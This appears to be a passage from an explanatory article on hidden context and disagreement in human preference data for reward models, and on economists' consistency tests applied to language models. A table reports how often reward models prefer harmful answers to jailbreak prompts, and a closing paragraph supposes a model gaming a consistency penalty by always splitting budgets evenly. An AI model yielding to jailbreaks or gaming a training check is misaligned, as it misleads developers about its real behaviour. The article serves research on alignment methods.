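David McGarvey proved in 1953 that consistent voters can produce any pattern of majority preferences. Applied to annotators ranking answers, his construction starts with any list that names a winner for every pair of answers, and adds two annotators for each pair. If x should beat y, the first annotator ranks x first, y second and the remaining answers below them in some order. The second ranks those remaining answers at the top in reverse order, then x, then y. Both prefer x to y, and their votes cancel out on every other pair. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which requires 90 annotators, and each intended winner gets 46 votes to 44.

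Hidden types can therefore explain any data that record only which answer won each pair, but the sizes of the majorities are more informative. An annotator with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", because all three together form a cycle. If every annotator has a consistent ranking, the shares who agree with each statement add up to at most 2.

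Three majorities of 60 percent are possible, since they add up to 1.8. They occur, for example, if 80 percent of the annotators split evenly among the three rankings in the table and the other 20 percent split evenly among the same rankings reversed. Majorities of 70 percent add up to 2.1, and no mix of consistent types can produce them. Careless errors that are equally likely on every pair don't make them possible either. If annotators mark the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, the highest possible sum falls to 1.95.

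Every ranking also agrees with at least one of the three statements, so the sum can't be below 1. With three answers, these are the only limits. If the three shares were random numbers between 0 and 1, they would break one of the limits a third of the time, so the test has limited power. The one-score formula is far stricter, because any two of the shares determine the third.

### When different people see different menus

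The limit of 2 also assumes that the same mix of annotators judges every pair. Suppose the annotators who care about accuracy only compare A with B, those who care about brevity only compare B with C, and those who care about warmth only compare C with A. Then A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, all unanimously. The shares add up to 3 because each pair has its own annotators and is therefore a separate context cell.

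Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, study this problem for menus of any size. In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog 25 percent of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75 percent of the time. Three quarters of cat people see a menu of cat and dog, while three quarters of dog people see a menu that also includes a fish, which nobody wants.

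| Menu | Cat people among those who see it | Dog people among those who see it | Share who choose a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 10% | 90% | 70% |

If everyone saw both menus, 62.5 percent would choose a dog from each, so the fish only seems to make dogs more attractive. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when menus depend on who is choosing, people whose own choices satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can together produce any pattern of choice probabilities. Without information about the choosers, nobody can tell such a pattern apart from a real effect of the menu.

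They found signs of it in two surveys that researchers often use to test theories of menu effects. The surveys cover how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Letting the menu affect utility improved the fit significantly, but not after they accounted for the travelers' characteristics (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping). The menus depended on the travelers because walking was an option only for people who lived within four miles of their destination, and driving only for those with a license and a car in the household.

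Menu effects remained in Expedia hotel bookings after the same adjustment. Tomlinson and colleagues then gave more weight to bookings from menus that the traveler had been unlikely to see. This weakened the menu effects involving price but did not remove them. The method works only if the recorded characteristics include everything about the traveler that influenced the menu. Developers who collect comparisons have an easier remedy, since they can assign pairs to annotators at random.

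### What a reward model learns when it ignores context

Even with random assignment, a single score has to combine the hidden types. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one. In the cycle above, all three answers have the same Borda count, so the reward model gives them equal scores and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), direct preference optimization also ranks answers by Borda count. This method trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

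The Borda count ignores how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when they read about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without it in 80 percent of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

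More comparisons wouldn't help. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, mentioning the grant would do harm on average, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no method can recover average utility from comparisons with hidden context.

Distributional preference learning makes hidden context visible by giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on information missing from the reward model's input. The measure r² summarizes this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves and not from hidden context.

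They tested the method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for both together. So the method detected that the combined data mixed two aims, although its input did not label them.

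They also checked which reward models could be vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to give a harmful answer. The cautious version in the table scores each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its range, so an answer that is good by one standard and terrible by another gets a low score.

| Comparisons used | Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
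|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | One score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | One score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

This dataset records the aim of each comparison, so a developer can train a separate reward model for each aim or give a single model the aim as an input. Separating the helpfulness comparisons raised agreement with annotators from 68.2 to 72.6 percent. Nobody inferred this context variable from the choices it explains, and it has only two values, so comparisons with the same aim can still contradict each other.

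### Lasting types or passing noise?

Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors of judgment as one kind of hidden context, so in their method a wide range of scores can come from noise as well as from lasting differences between people. The range alone doesn't show the cause. This matters because a developer would average out noise but might train a chatbot to serve different people differently.

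Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous comparisons can't distinguish between some causes of disagreement. An even split between answers A and B could mean that every annotator chooses at random, that half always prefer A and the other half B, or that everyone thinks the answers are equally good and marks one only because the form requires it.

Asking the same person twice separates lasting differences from the rest. If everyone tosses a coin, two marks by one annotator differ half the time, as often as marks by two different annotators. If each annotator has a fixed preference, two marks by the same person never differ. In general,

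disagreement between people − disagreement within one person = τ/2,

where τ measures lasting differences and runs from 0 to 1. Adding a "no preference" button then shows how many people had no preference to report. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed these results on simulated data. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a coin toss look like a lasting preference, so the second question should come much later.

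Larger menus also reveal more about types. Suppose half the annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C and half rank C ≻ B ≻ A. They split evenly on every pair, just as a population with all six rankings equally common would. But if annotators pick the best of all three answers, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for a standard family of models with normally distributed tastes, choices among three answers are necessary and sufficient to recover how tastes for different answers are correlated.

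Other researchers keep the ordinary comparisons but record who made them, and infer a type for each user. Poddar and colleagues proposed one such method, variational preference learning, in 2024. An encoder turns a user's comparisons into a list of numbers that describes the user's type, and another part of the program uses that list to score answers. A penalty keeps the list close to a standard value unless departing from it improves the predictions. This discourages types that explain very little, as Liang's penalty for each extra preference order does.

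The penalty can also eliminate real types. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated users who each valued one of four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness. In every setting they tried, the method gave all users practically the same type. It predicted correctly 57.1 percent of the time, no better than a model that gives each answer a single score, which was correct 57.4 percent of the time.

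For each user, Kim and Kim add an imaginary opposite who makes every choice the other way, and they train the encoder to give the opposite user the opposite type. Accuracy rose to 62.2 percent. This gain is better evidence for the types than their variety is, because even someone who answers at random has an opposite, and the rule therefore pushes the encoder to find a type for that person. Kim and Kim also knew that four types existed because they had created them, and nobody knows this about real annotators.

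A stronger safeguard is to infer the type from some of a user's choices and test it on others. In the training formula that Kim and Kim use, the comparisons to be predicted come from the same set that the encoder reads, so the type can be fitted to the choices it is supposed to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a method that splits each user's comparisons into two separate sets, one for inferring tastes and one for the personalized reward. A type that captured only noise in one set would not help predict the choices in the other.

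*VISTA* (2026) describes a system that uses context supplied by users themselves. It infers each user's values from a few survey answers, learns to predict answers it hasn't seen, and uses the values to steer a language model. Its developers measure success as the difference between steering with each user's own values and steering with values shuffled among users. That difference would be zero if other users' values worked just as well, however varied the inferred values were.

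### Do language models choose consistently?

Economists also give language models the tests they designed for people. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes an early study in which Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four tasks, higher than that of human subjects. The tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, and Andrews expects tests with more goods and budgets to find more violations. Such tests would cost little, because a language model can answer thousands of questions.

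*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models from six developers on choices between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, and the model had to answer with a single letter. A language model picks its next word, or piece of a word, by scoring every candidate and drawing one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. (A temperature setting controls how random the draw is.) This rule is the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula with more options, so for any single prompt, every language model maximizes a utility with random noise, whatever it answers, and the theory can fail only if the scores have to agree across prompts.

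Buchanan and Foster therefore compared answers to different prompts. All twelve models favored portfolios with higher returns and lower risk, and their rankings of three portfolios rarely formed cycles. The models did much worse when the change in the prompt should have made no difference. In one test, options A and B were the same portfolio. In another, the menu included an added third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the other two. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

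| Model | Same portfolio twice | No cycles | Worse portfolio added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

GPT-4o's 0.009 means that when the two portfolios were identical, the model gave one letter more than 99 percent of the probability on average. The choice doesn't matter in that case, but the same bias can decide between portfolios that are almost equally good. In the last column, Buchanan and Foster use a stricter form of IIA than the one for menus. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in those odds. Even a change that large may not reverse a strong preference,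 and they conclude that the models' rankings are more stable than the strength of their preferences.

The high scores for avoiding cycles depend partly on a decision about context. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and averaged the results, which removes any constant advantage of being listed first. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model generally favors, but an investor who asks once gets advice based on a single order, including any bias from that order.

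The models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but far fewer when models reasoned longer. The results for single-letter answers may therefore understate how consistent a model can be.

Changes in wording can have large effects too. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then posed concrete versions of each. The probability of following a principle shifted between the general question and the concrete versions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

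With ten general and ten concrete answers to compare, a model that answered at random would show an average shift of about 18 points. The observed shifts are about twice that, but not all of them are inconsistencies. In one concrete case, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by hitting one person, and in another it has to hit two. Someone who accepts the first and refuses the second may just care how many people are hit. Gu and colleagues also ask whether people in general value looks over money in a partner, and compare the answer with the choice of a fictional character, Peter. A model could answer those two questions differently without contradicting itself.

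### Is the prompt a context or a frame?

Suppose a language model makes the same two purchases as the soup-and-salad shopper. If it was prompted on Monday to shop for someone with a cold and on Tuesday to shop for someone on a diet, the purchases suit two different people. If the prompts differed only in whether soup or salad came first, the model wasted money. The order of the items is a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's sense, because it doesn't affect which basket is better.

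Personas, the roles that a prompt asks a model to play, are the most disputed case. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that assigning roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. This drop may only mean that the personas have different tastes, unless purchases by the same persona also conflict with each other.

Personas can have preferences stable enough to measure. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate utility function to each of six personas, and to the model without a persona, over 6,000 tasks. With this many tasks, a persona's choices could contradict each other in many ways. Each persona's favorite and least favorite tasks were the ones its prompt would lead you to expect. The utilities of an "evil" persona ran opposite to those of several others, so a single utility function for all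 of them would have fitted badly.

Whether a language model's choices are judged consistent depends on which differences between prompts count as context. For example, an experimenter might test two personas, with five wordings of the task for each persona and ten budgets for each wording, which gives 100 purchases.

| What may change the model's tastes | Context cells | Pairs of purchases at different budgets that could conflict |
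|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4,500 |
| The persona | 2 | 2,250 |
| The persona and the wording | 10 | 450 |
| The whole prompt, including prices | 100 | 0 |

Andrews would allow a model's choices to vary with the persona but not with the wording. He proposes penalizing violations of GARP during training. A developer would generate shopping problems, keep the persona fixed within each batch, describe each problem in several ways, and train the model to bring its efficiency index closer to 1. The developer would not need to label the right answers. Andrews reports no experiments with this penalty, but he cites related work from 2026 in which Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP, and its predictions of real consumers' choices improved substantially.

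Andrews stresses that such a penalty can make a model's choices coherent but can't make its goals good. A model could also avoid the penalty by always spending half of the budget on each good, whoever it was shopping for. The choice of cells would also affect what the model learned. If the penalty pooled all personas, training would push the model to buy the same food for the person with a cold and the person on a diet. If every wording had its own cell, a model could buy mostly soup whenever soup came first on the list without being penalized, and training would leave that habit in place.
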